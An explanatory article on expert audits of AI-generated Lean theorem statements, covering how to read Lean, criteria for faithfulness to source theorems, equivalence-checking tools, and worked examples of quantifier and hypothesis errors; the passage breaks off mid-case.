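# Expert audits of machine-generated theorem statements: checking that formal mathematics says what its source says

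## Why a machine-checked theorem still needs a human reader

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, down to the axioms and the rules of logic. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and AI systems can now translate whole textbooks and research papers into it, a task called autoformalization. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement (the code that states the claim) follows from the axioms. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the textbook, so someone who can read both has to compare them.

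In a statement audit, an expert compares each formal statement with its source statement, the sentence or passage it should express, and decides whether the two make the same mathematical claim. If they do, the formal statement is faithful.

Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while working at Microsoft. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics on which most Lean projects build. It now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). People review what goes into Mathlib, so an auditor who trusts its definition of a prime number or an integral can concentrate on the new code.

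Lean code compiles when every name refers to something, every operation applies to objects of the right kind, and every proof is valid. Lean does not check whether the code means what its author intended.

### Reading one theorem

The following theorem is slightly adapted from the guide *How to read Lean*. It means that if a number lies strictly between −1 and 1, so do all its positive whole-number powers.

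```lean
theorem abs_pow_lt_one {R : Type} [LinearOrderedRing R]
    (a : R) (n : ℕ) (ha : |a| < 1) (hn : n ≠ 0) :
    |a ^ n| < 1 := by
  sorry
```

After the keyword and the theorem's name, the pieces are these:

- `{R : Type}` introduces the number system. Everything in Lean has a type, roughly as every object in ordinary mathematics belongs to some set. The theorem leaves open which type R is.
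- `[LinearOrderedRing R]` is a typeclass constraint, an assumption in square brackets that gives R some structure. Here R must be a system whose elements one can add, subtract, multiply and compare in size. The integers, the rationals and the real numbers all qualify.
- `(a : R) (n : ℕ)` introduces the variables: an element a of R and a natural number n. The words "for all" do not appear, but the theorem covers every such a and n.
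- `(ha : |a| < 1) (hn : n ≠ 0)` gives two hypotheses. The labels `ha` and `hn` are only names by which a proof can refer to them.
- `|a ^ n| < 1`, after the last free-standing colon, is the conclusion.

Everything here before `:=` is the statement, and the proof follows it. A reader who only wants to know what someone has proved can skip the proof, but not the definitions and notation used in the statement, because the statement's meaning depends on them.

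The theorem above has the word `sorry` where its proof should be. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains that Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning, so the theorem would compile although nobody has proved it. Translation systems make use of this. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first produces compiling statements for a whole book, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. It then freezes the statements and fills in the proofs one at a time, so a mistake in a statement remains even when the proof is correct.

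The theorem fails without the hypothesis `hn`. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and any number to the power 0 is 1, so for n = 0 the conclusion would be 1 < 1. A restriction that a claim needs in order to hold is called a side condition. In print, a phrase like "positive powers" supplies this one, and few readers notice it.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, was himself formalizing a proof of it when an Anthropic model completed one in September 2026, an event that Buzzard describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). In a November post on the same blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that defines a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem` as follows:

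```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In English, the line is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". This statement is false, although it compiles and looks at first glance like Fermat's theorem. It omits the requirement that a, b and c be positive. Since ℕ contains 0, a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and so is 1³ + 0³ = 1³, where only one of the numbers is 0.

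A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can exclude the trivial solutions in at least two ways. The version in Mathlib uses the natural numbers and requires a, b and c to be non-zero. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* instead gives the variables the type ℕ+, the positive integers, and derives this form from Mathlib's. A restriction can therefore appear in the hypotheses or in a variable's type, and an auditor who finds it missing from one has to check the other before objecting.

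Buzzard's code names a statement without proving it, which Lean allows for any statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns newcomers that it is easy to define the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and give it a name, but that doing so proves nothing. Lean also doesn't check that a name matches its statement, so someone can attach the label `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a complicated formula that has little to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

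Because the Fermat line is false, Lean would reject every attempted proof of it, and anyone trying to write one would eventually discover the zeros. Failed proofs would not reveal a mistake that makes a true statement weaker. If a translator had written the theorem for n = 3 only, the statement would still be true, and Mathlib already contains a proof of it, which Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* credits to a team from a conference in Luminy in March 2024. The code would compile with a complete proof under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, but it would cover only a small fraction of the theorem.

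Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with such code, and for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with compiling code could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

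A finished proof is some evidence that the formal statement is right. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose formal statement rests on thousands of lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification), and he thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that the system had proved it. This reasoning seems sound for random slips, since they will usually make a delicate classification false and so unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence against slips that make a theorem easier to prove.

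### What the checker guarantees

Lean's kernel checks each finished proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict tests. In everyday work, a double tick in the editor is enough. It means the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The tick can still appear when an earlier result rests on a `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so the next test is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof, or of a result it relies on, is missing.

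lean4checker goes further by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. The strictest test uses a tool called comparator, which the manual recommends when someone may be trying to cheat. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it, and checks that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file.

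Each of these tests depends on the formal statement being right. For the first three, the manual requires the user to believe that the statement corresponds to its intended meaning. For comparator, the statement in the trusted file has to be correct, and the manual lists human error in writing it as a remaining risk. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and make the human responsible for it. The kernel is also software, and Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let an invalid proof through. Fixing such faults makes proof checking more reliable, but it doesn't correct a theorem that has the wrong hypotheses.

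Even when a formal statement is faithful to its source, Lean's acceptance of a proof also does not show that the source's own proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot, GPT-6 Astra, a wrong proof of a true claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid proof with the correct roots, which established the theorem but did not reveal the error in the written argument.

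Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. One is to find any Lean proof of a statement that people have already translated correctly. The other, which they consider much harder, is to translate an entire text, including its definitions, statements and arguments, while preserving its meaning. A statement audit covers only the definitions and statements, and an auditor would rightly pass the polynomial theorem.

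### From single theorems to whole books

For most of the history of proof assistants, people wrote the code by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted verified, ran from December 2020 to July 2022, according to *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026). Projects like these had one main theorem to get right, and the people who wrote its formal statement spent months or years on the mathematics behind it.

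*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether language models could translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers had Codex, a model for writing computer code, translate 150 competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, and then inspected every translation by hand. They judged 38 of them perfect, or 25.3%. The most common fault, in 46 translations, was a failure to match an informal notion to its formal definition. For example, the model often failed to match the phrase "the greatest possible value" to the function that Isabelle provides for it. Assumptions were missing or inconsistent in 26 translations. Isabelle could have rejected the output that was not valid code, but the researchers had to read the rest to judge whether it was correct.

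A person can manage to read 150 short problems, but by 2026 the output had grown to the size of books. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a system that translated a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week for around $100,000. The result has about 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 declarations (named definitions, theorems and lemmas). In May, a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 textbooks. Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

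People need to read only the statements that readers will cite and the definitions those statements use. A helper lemma deep inside a proof can differ from the one in the book without weakening the main theorem, because Lean has checked that the proof works with the lemma as written. Gloeckle and colleagues chose 340 theorems and definitions as the targets of their project, partly to limit the reviewing. For a research paper, they expect people to need to review only a few dozen lines of definitions and final theorem statements.

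A textbook has many important statements to check rather than one main theorem. Wang and colleagues ran their system on 479 pages of real analysis, convex analysis and research exposition, which yielded 875 theorems and lemmas to prove. If an expert needed ten minutes for each (an assumption, and probably a low one for hard material), reading them once would take about 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. The system took about three weeks to translate the books and write the proofs.

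### The four checks

Someone with hundreds of statements to compare needs a fixed idea of what to look for. In the audit behind *M2F*, experts compared each formal statement with its source passage on four points:

1. Quantifier structure and order. "For every" and "there exists" should apply to the same variables in the same order as in the source, including any "for every" that the prose leaves implicit.
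2. Side conditions and domain restrictions, for example that a set is non-empty or a function is measurable, integrable or bounded.
3. The logical strength of the conclusion.
4. Assumptions that the translation has added without notice, such as an extra typeclass constraint, or has left out.

A statement passes only if the auditor judges it equivalent in mathematical content to the source. Buzzard's Fermat line meets the first point, since all four variables are correctly placed under "for all". Its conclusion is also the right inequality. It fails the second point because it omits the restriction to positive numbers. An auditor could equally record this fault under the fourth point, as a missing assumption.

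## What it means for a formal statement to be faithful

The standard in Wang and colleagues' audit is equivalence in mathematical content, a term that needs its own definition. In logic, two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. An auditor can't apply that definition here because one of the two statements is an English sentence, which Lean can't prove anything about, and because the definition, taken literally, makes all proved theorems equivalent to one another.

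An auditor also cannot insist on one correct wording. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that an informal statement may have several good formalizations, which differ in their names, structure or level of abstraction. The two versions of Fermat's Last Theorem described above are an example. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) allow for this variety by defining a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the original sentence. Nobody writes out all those statements, so the definition still depends on what a competent reader would accept.

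### Two questions

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, break equivalence into two yes-or-no questions. They used an AI system to translate part of J. C. Butcher's textbook *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, and then asked of each result:

1. Does the Lean statement imply the source statement?
2. Does the source statement imply the Lean statement?

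The table gives the four possible outcomes. The examples use the source sentence "every continuous real-valued function on the interval [0, 1] is bounded".

| Lean implies source? | Source implies Lean? | Verdict | Acceptable? | What the Lean statement might claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | Yes | For every continuous f on [0, 1] there is an M with −M ≤ f(x) ≤ M for all x |
| Yes | No | Stronger | Yes | Every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded and has a maximum |
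| No | Yes | Different | No | Every differentiable function on [0, 1] is bounded |
| No | No | Different | No | Every differentiable function on [0, 1] is bounded and has a maximum |

Meek and colleagues accept a formal statement that is stronger than the textbook's theorem, because a proof of it also proves the theorem. For example, Butcher's Theorem 406C states that a certain error bound holds for some constants C and D. The Lean version gives formulas for C and D, so the textbook's claim follows immediately. Read strictly, Wang and colleagues' rule would exclude this translation because it is not equivalent to the original.

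An extra hypothesis, as in the third row, makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. This is easy to get wrong, since the hypothesis can look like extra content. Meek and colleagues warn the language model that grades their statements about this mistake.

They also allow for two ways a good translation can look wrong. First, a textbook often states a hypothesis in the paragraph before the theorem, for instance that a function is Lipschitz (its values can't change faster than a fixed rate). That hypothesis counts as part of the source, so a Lean theorem that includes it is not adding an assumption. Second, several Lean theorems may together cover one theorem in the book, say one for x < 0 and another for x ≥ 0. The grader should then judge them jointly.

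The rule about joint coverage is flawed because it gives an acceptable grade to a group of theorems that covers only some of the cases, provided those cases are right. Butcher's Theorem 550A concerns n × n matrices of every size, but the AI system produced only seven Lean theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7. The grader rejected them, and Meek and colleagues rightly agreed, because no finite list of sizes gives the general result. Under the rule as worded, however, the seven theorems could have passed as partial coverage.

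### Why any two proved theorems imply each other

All the statements in the table's last column are true, and so is the source. In logic, "P implies Q" holds whenever Q is true, so someone who has to derive Q from P can ignore P and prove Q directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", which are logically equivalent in Lean because Mathlib contains proofs of both. If we took the two questions this literally, the answer to both would be "yes" in every row of the table, and every verdict would be Faithful.

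Statements that Lean can refute have the same problem, since a false statement implies everything. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero is equivalent, in this sense, to 2 + 2 = 5. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition has this problem too, because it requires only provable equivalence. Once mathematicians have proved a theorem, any other proved theorem counts as a faithful translation of it. Their software gives Lean at most 30 seconds to prove each implication, so Lean will often fail to find the irrelevant proof. But this protection depends on the prover being weak, and provers are improving.

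Mathematicians don't usually read "implies" so literally. Most would say that the theorem about differentiable functions does not imply the theorem about continuous ones, because the first theorem does not cover the continuous functions that are not differentiable. They mean that there is no fairly short argument that gets from the first statement to the second and makes real use of the first. Meek and colleagues' grading rules require semantic similarity as well as the two implications, which excludes the primes-and-√2 kind of answer, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

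### Requiring the proof to use the other statement

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, tried to automate the mathematician's reading with a program called BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence). It compares a new formal statement with a reference, which is an already trusted formal version of the same theorem.

Lean has a built-in test for whether two expressions become the same once it has unfolded the definitions and done the computations. For comparing theorems this test is too strict. It treats n + 0 and n as the same natural number, but not 0 + n and n, because of the way Lean defines addition. BEq relaxes it by allowing a short proof:

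1. The program adds one of the two statements to Lean as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof, so that other proofs can use it.
2. It tries to prove the other statement. It starts with `exact?`, a command that looks for an existing result that finishes the job. If that fails, a language model writes several attempts, in which it may use only eleven proof commands.
3. It accepts an attempt only if Lean accepts the proof and the proof uses the statement added in step 1.
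4. It swaps the two statements and repeats the process. The pair passes only if both directions succeed.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements contains a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One Lean version assumes that the size of the group is `Even`, and another assumes that it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. BEq can derive the second version from the first without proving anything about groups, by converting the hypothesis in one line and then applying the first version.

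Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 pairs that experts had labelled. It accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. Lean's built-in test accepted only 8 of the 70.

A pair that fails BEq may still be equivalent, since the proof search can stop too early. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with other translations of the same sentences, which two language models had graded as faithful. BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent and found no proof for the other 70.

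It is also hard to say when a proof really uses a statement. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) developed BEq+, a version of BEq that replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. They noticed that an unrestricted `exact?` would make unrelated true theorems look equivalent, so they limited it to the statement under comparison. Li and colleagues found that this wasn't enough, because a later command can still finish the proof from the library alone, and a proof can mention a statement without needing it. They collected 100 non-equivalent pairs of statements, many of them designed to exploit this weakness, and BEq+ accepted 54. On ordinary translations, it wrongly accepted only 10 of 934 non-equivalent pairs.

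Li and colleagues fix in advance the four kinds of steps that may lead from one statement to the other: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, changing variables, and weakening (for example, dropping one half of an "and"). They count two statements as equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. A program then checks the finished proof for any other steps.

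To test this, they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write proofs for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. Under two of the four prompts, Lean accepted its proofs in both directions for more than 40 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. The inspection program rejected all of these, and under the best prompt it certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs. The perfect score on the 104 pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had originally labelled them equivalent, and Li and colleagues reviewed most of them precisely because their own programs had not certified them. It is more reassuring that their search program, which uses no language model, accepted none of the 832 pairs that the benchmark originally labelled non-equivalent.

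All these methods compare code with code, so a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. Such mistakes can be common. Poiroux and colleagues checked the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a standard set of 371 undergraduate exercises, and found errors in 118. The methods also require a reference, which someone auditing a newly translated textbook usually doesn't have.

A human auditor can still use the idea behind BEq. Two statements make the same claim if you can get from each to the other by unfolding definitions and rewriting, but probably not if you have to prove the theorem again to connect them.

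### When a type supplies part of the claim

Even with this standard, experts can disagree about a very short statement. One of the exercises in Zhang and colleagues' test set asks the reader to show that the map from a group G to the product G × H that sends x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. "Injective" means that different elements go to different places, and a homomorphism is a map that respects multiplication. The Lean translation, case B-091, assumes that G and H are groups and concludes:

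```lean
Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

This line states that the map is injective. It doesn't need a separate claim that the map is a homomorphism, because `MonoidHom.inl G H` is Mathlib's name for this map and its type is the type of homomorphisms, which means Mathlib has already shown that the map is one.

Three reviewers scored the translation from 0 to 10, where 9 or more meant faithful. They gave it 7, 10 and 6, so the majority rejected it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated.

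The translation is faithful by the two-question test, since a reader only has to look up `MonoidHom.inl` to recover the textbook's claim. It would also be odd to accept the type ℕ+ as a way to state that the numbers in Fermat's theorem are positive but reject a type as a way to state that a map is a homomorphism. The reviewers who gave low scores have a point if the translation is meant as an exercise, because the textbook asks for two proofs and a student or an AI system working from the Lean version has to supply only one.

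A definition in Meek and colleagues' translation raises a similar question. Butcher calls a matrix stable if some constant C bounds the size of all its powers. In Lean, `PowerBounded M a` means that a given number M bounds the size of all the powers of a. The language model graded this as Different because the Lean version requires a specific bound. Two of the researchers graded it as faithful because `∃ M, PowerBounded M a` ("there is an M such that...") recovers Butcher's definition, and Mathlib often handles definitions this way. Their grade is reasonable as long as the theorems that use the definition include the "there is", so an auditor who passes the definition should check those theorems too.

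### When the Lean theorem has fewer hypotheses

Butcher's Theorem 523A assumes that three matrices are positive semi-definite, which is roughly the matrix version of being at least zero, and then states an identity about a family of numerical methods. The Lean version drops the assumptions. Meek and colleagues consider this mathematically correct because the identity is purely algebraic and holds without them. Similarly, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² holds for all numbers, even if a book states it only for numbers that are not negative.

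The Lean statement implies the textbook's, since an identity that always holds also holds under extra assumptions. The textbook's statement does not imply the Lean one unless the reader proves the general identity from scratch. By the table above, the verdict should be Stronger, which is acceptable. But the language model answered Different, and Meek and colleagues call that answer correct.

This contradicts their rubric. They discuss the theorem as an example of a generalization, and elsewhere they list removed hypotheses among the reasons the model gets the direction of implication wrong. "Different" may be a slip for "Stronger". Either way, Theorem 523A should pass, and a careful auditor would note which hypotheses were removed.

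A missing hypothesis is harmless only if the theorem is still true without it. A complete Lean proof shows that it is. If the proof is still a `sorry`, the auditor has to work out whether the hypothesis was needed, as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### When the source is wrong or unclear

So far the source has been a correct, clear statement, but published theorems contain slips. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They list ten slips in nine of the papers, nearly all of them trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2, so it needs the condition n ≥ 3. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a set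 to be non-empty. A definition in another paper has "least" where the author must have meant "greatest", because the set has no lower bound.

Suppose the Lean version of Bhargava's theorem includes the condition n ≥ 3. Under the two-question test, it fails with the verdict Different, because it doesn't imply the printed theorem, which mistakenly covers n = 2 as well. A translation that repeats the mistake would pass as faithful, even though it can't be proved. An auditor therefore has to decide, before asking the two questions, whether the source is what the author wrote or what the author meant.

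Browning and colleagues correct a faulty statement to match what they presume the author meant, and they ask the author when they can't tell. Their collection, AnnalsChallenge, is a set of theorems for AI systems to prove, and a false theorem would be useless for that.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep the imprecisions in the 227 statements they took from four university textbooks. They flag 18 statements that are false as written or that lost necessary context when copied from the book. A translation system can translate such a statement literally or repair it, and a grader might reject either choice, so Zhang and colleagues don't automatically count a rejection as the system's error. They also repeat their main measurements without the 18 statements. Keeping the original wording makes sense for a study of how well systems translate, because correcting the statements would change the test.

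For a translated textbook that other people will build on, following the author's intended meaning seems better than translating literally, provided the record shows what the auditor changed, because a literal translation of a false theorem is accurate but useless. Still, translators shouldn't be free to add hypotheses and call them repairs. The condition n ≥ 3 repairs Bhargava's theorem because the case n = 2 is false, but it would exclude a true case from a theorem that holds for n = 2. Browning and colleagues give a reason for each correction they list and, where they can, show how the printed version fails.

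Some source statements look mistaken but are correct. In case A-030, another exercise from Zhang and colleagues' set, the claim is that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices "closed under products and inverses (i.e., a matrix group)" contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation follows the words closely, but it is false. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis in the Lean version without containing the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2. The low scores are right, because a mathematician would understand from "matrix group" that every matrix in the set has an ordinary inverse, and the translation loses that part of the meaning.

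Faithfulness is hardest to judge when the source has two sensible readings. Browning and colleagues report that papers often don't specify which Fourier transform they mean, or what counts as a solution of a differential equation. A solution might be a function with all the derivatives that appear in the equation, or a "weak" solution, which satisfies the equation only in an averaged sense. These readings lead to different theorems, and an auditor who can't tell from the rest of the paper which one is meant may have to ask the author.

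## Quantifiers and the order they come in

After settling what the source means, an auditor begins the four checks with the quantifiers, the phrases "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Each quantifier introduces a variable, and its scope is the part of the statement where that variable keeps its meaning.

Order matters when a statement mixes the two kinds. Take a function f on the real numbers and compare these claims:

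- ∀ x, ∃ C, |f(x)| ≤ C: for every x there is a bound C.
- ∃ C, ∀ x, |f(x)| ≤ C: there is one bound C that works for every x.

When C comes after x, it may depend on x. The claim is then true of any function, since we can choose C = |f(x)|. When C comes first, we have to choose it before we know x, so the claim means that f is bounded. This is false for f(x) = x, because whatever C we choose, x = |C| + 1 is larger. Swapping two neighbouring "for all"s, or two neighbouring "there exists"s, does not change the meaning.

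Putting quantifiers in the wrong order can make a hard theorem trivial. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the problem of proving that some positive integer k makes k·2ⁿ + 1 composite (not prime) for every positive integer n. The Lean translation had "for all k" instead of "there exists k". That statement is false, since k = n = 1 gives 3, so anyone trying to prove it would soon notice. But if the translator had kept both quantifiers and swapped them, k could depend on n. Taking k = 2ⁿ + 2 would then give (2ⁿ + 1)², which is composite, and Lean would accept this easy proof. The real problem needs a single k that works for every n, such as 78,557.

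Nobody seems to have counted how often formal statements contain quantifier errors. The nearest figure comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in the collection, 140 of them in a class that covers wrong quantifiers, wrong logical connectives and omitted hypotheses.

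### Which side of the colon

Every variable that a Lean theorem lists before its main colon gets a "for all" in front of the whole conclusion. An entry in the list can mention only earlier entries, but otherwise their order makes no difference. What matters is whether a variable is in the list or after the colon:

```lean
theorem bound_at_each_point (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) :
    ∃ C : ℝ, |f x| ≤ C := ⟨|f x|, le_rfl⟩

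theorem one_bound_for_all (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
    ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ, |f x| ≤ C := by sorry
```

`bound_at_each_point` is trivial and has a one-line proof. `one_bound_for_all` means that every function is bounded, which is false. A translator who moves x into the variable list can turn a theorem about boundedness into a trivial one.

The opposite mistake is to require a statement to hold for every value of a constant when the original statement is only that some value exists. ProverBench is a set of competition and textbook problems released with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean users began finding errors in it within hours, in a discussion that Rute started (*ProverBench*, 2025). One of its calculus problems includes the "+ C" of an indefinite integral. The translation puts C in the variable list, so the equation has to hold for every C, including both 0 and 1.

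Quantifier scope also needs checking within hypotheses. "If f(x) = 0 for all x, then f is the zero function" is true by definition, and its hypothesis in Lean is `(h : ∀ x, f x = 0)`. If x moves to the variable list and the hypothesis becomes `(h : f x = 0)`, the theorem means that a function that is zero for at least one x is zero everywhere. Missing parentheses have the same effect. Lean's ∀ extends as far to the right as it can, so `(∀ x, f x = 0) → f = 0` is true but `∀ x, f x = 0 → f = 0` is false. Both people and language models make this mistake. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) takes "wrong scope" from two earlier lists of errors, one based on 604,000 faulty translations by students and the other on translations by language models.

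A "there exists" in a hypothesis can safely become a "for all" in the variable list. The theorem "if n = 2k for some k, then n² is even" may appear in Lean with `(k : ℕ) (h : n = 2 * k)` before the colon. Since the conclusion doesn't mention k, proving it for every k that fits is equivalent to proving it whenever some k fits. An auditor should check whether the "there exists" was in a hypothesis before calling the change an error.

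A restriction on a variable should also be joined to the rest of the statement with "if" after "for all" and with "and" after "there exists". One translation in Wang and colleagues' *FormalRx* was meant to assume that the numbers a₁, …, aₙ are distinct, but it assumed that, for all i and j, i ≠ j *and* aᵢ ≠ aⱼ. This fails whenever i = j, so the hypothesis can never hold. Using "if" with "there exists" makes a claim too easy to satisfy. "Some p is an even prime greater than 2" is false, but "there is a p such that, *if* p > 2, then p is an even prime" is true, because p = 0 satisfies it.

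### Quantifiers that the prose leaves out

Textbooks often omit the words "for all". "A continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded" is about every such function, but "a continuous function can be nowhere differentiable" is about at least one. Readers can tell which quantifier "a" stands for only from the meaning.

Sometimes the source leaves out a quantifier. A problem by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. It asks whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. The version in *Formal Conjectures* originally covered every N ≥ 1, which makes the answer trivially no, because for N = 1 the sets A = B = {1} have only the sum 2, which is prime. Green meant sufficiently large N, that is, "there is an N₀ such that for all N ≥ N₀", and the corrected statement includes this condition.

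"Infinitely many" also contains quantifiers. In another ProverBench problem, the claim is that infinitely many pairs of positive integers (p, q) approximate a given real number to within 1/q². The translation requires a pair for each positive n, but the same pair could serve for every n, as Niels Voss noted in Rute's thread. The translation also introduces an extra p and q at the start and never uses them.

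A Lean theorem can have a "for all" that doesn't appear in its written statement. A file can declare a variable once, near the top, and Lean adds it to every later theorem that mentions it. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs exactly k colours and has certain other properties. In the original translation, the set of vertices V was one of these file-level variables, so the statement fixed V before k and r. No finite V can work for every k, because a graph that needs k colours has at least k vertices. The correction introduces V after k and r, with "there exist a V and a graph on V".

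Yes-or-no questions have a related problem. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether any group has a certain kind of covering by pieces of different sizes. The Lean version listed the group G before the colon and then stated "G has such a covering if and only if *answer*", where a solver replaces *answer* with True or False. There, True means that every group has such a covering, and False means that none has. If some groups had one and others didn't, neither answer would be provable. The corrected version moves G inside the question, after "there exists".

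### A variable that nobody introduced

Another ProverBench problem asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ, for any positive integers x, y, k, m and n. The Lean version takes all five variables from `PNat`, the type of positive integers. Without its type conversions, its only hypothesis, labelled `h`, is:

```lean
∃ z : PNat, x^m + y^n = z
```

The conclusion, in which `∣` means "divides", is:

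```lean
¬((4 * k * x * y - 1) ∣ z)
```

The z in the conclusion was evidently meant to stand for xᵐ + yⁿ. But the scope of `∃ z` ends with the hypothesis, so the z in the conclusion is a new variable that was never introduced.

Lean could reject the unknown name, but when its `autoImplicit` option is on, it can treat the name as a variable and silently add a "for all" at the front. The hypothesis `h` is then useless, since xᵐ + yⁿ always equals some positive integer, and the theorem means that 4kxy − 1 never divides any z. Voss refuted it by setting x, y, k, m and n to 1 and z to 3, since 4kxy − 1 is then 3, which divides z. The original claim still holds for these values, because xᵐ + yⁿ is 2, which 3 does not divide.

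In the same thread, Thomas Zhu advises turning `autoImplicit` off for every statement a language model writes. This is a good rule because Lean then reports the unknown name. An automatic "for all" isn't always harmful, though. Another ProverBench theorem is meant to give the derivative of eˣ at x = e, but never defines e, so Lean takes e to be any real number. The result is true and more general than the exercise, so an auditor could pass it as Stronger.

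### Case A-005: a loop that drops out

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows how a condition can lose its content while its first two quantifiers stay in place. The source is an exercise about a complex analytic function g on a domain Z, an open and connected region of the complex plane ℂ. A logarithm of g is an analytic function G with g = e^G. The exercise is to prove that g has a logarithm exactly when

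1. g is never 0 on Z, and
2. g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point within ℂ∖{0}, the plane without 0.

The condition about loops is necessary. If Z is ℂ∖{0} and g(z) = z, then g is never 0, but it has no logarithm. The unit circle goes around the missing point, so it can't shrink to a point within Z.

An AI agent translated the condition about loops as follows:

```lean
∀ x : ↑Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
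  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g (x : ℂ)) (g (x : ℂ)),
    Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

A `Path x x` is a loop, a path from x back to x. `Path.refl _` is the path that stays at one point, and `Homotopic` means one path can deform continuously into the other. In English, the code means "for every point x in Z and every loop γ at x, there is a loop γ₀ at g(x) that can shrink to a point".

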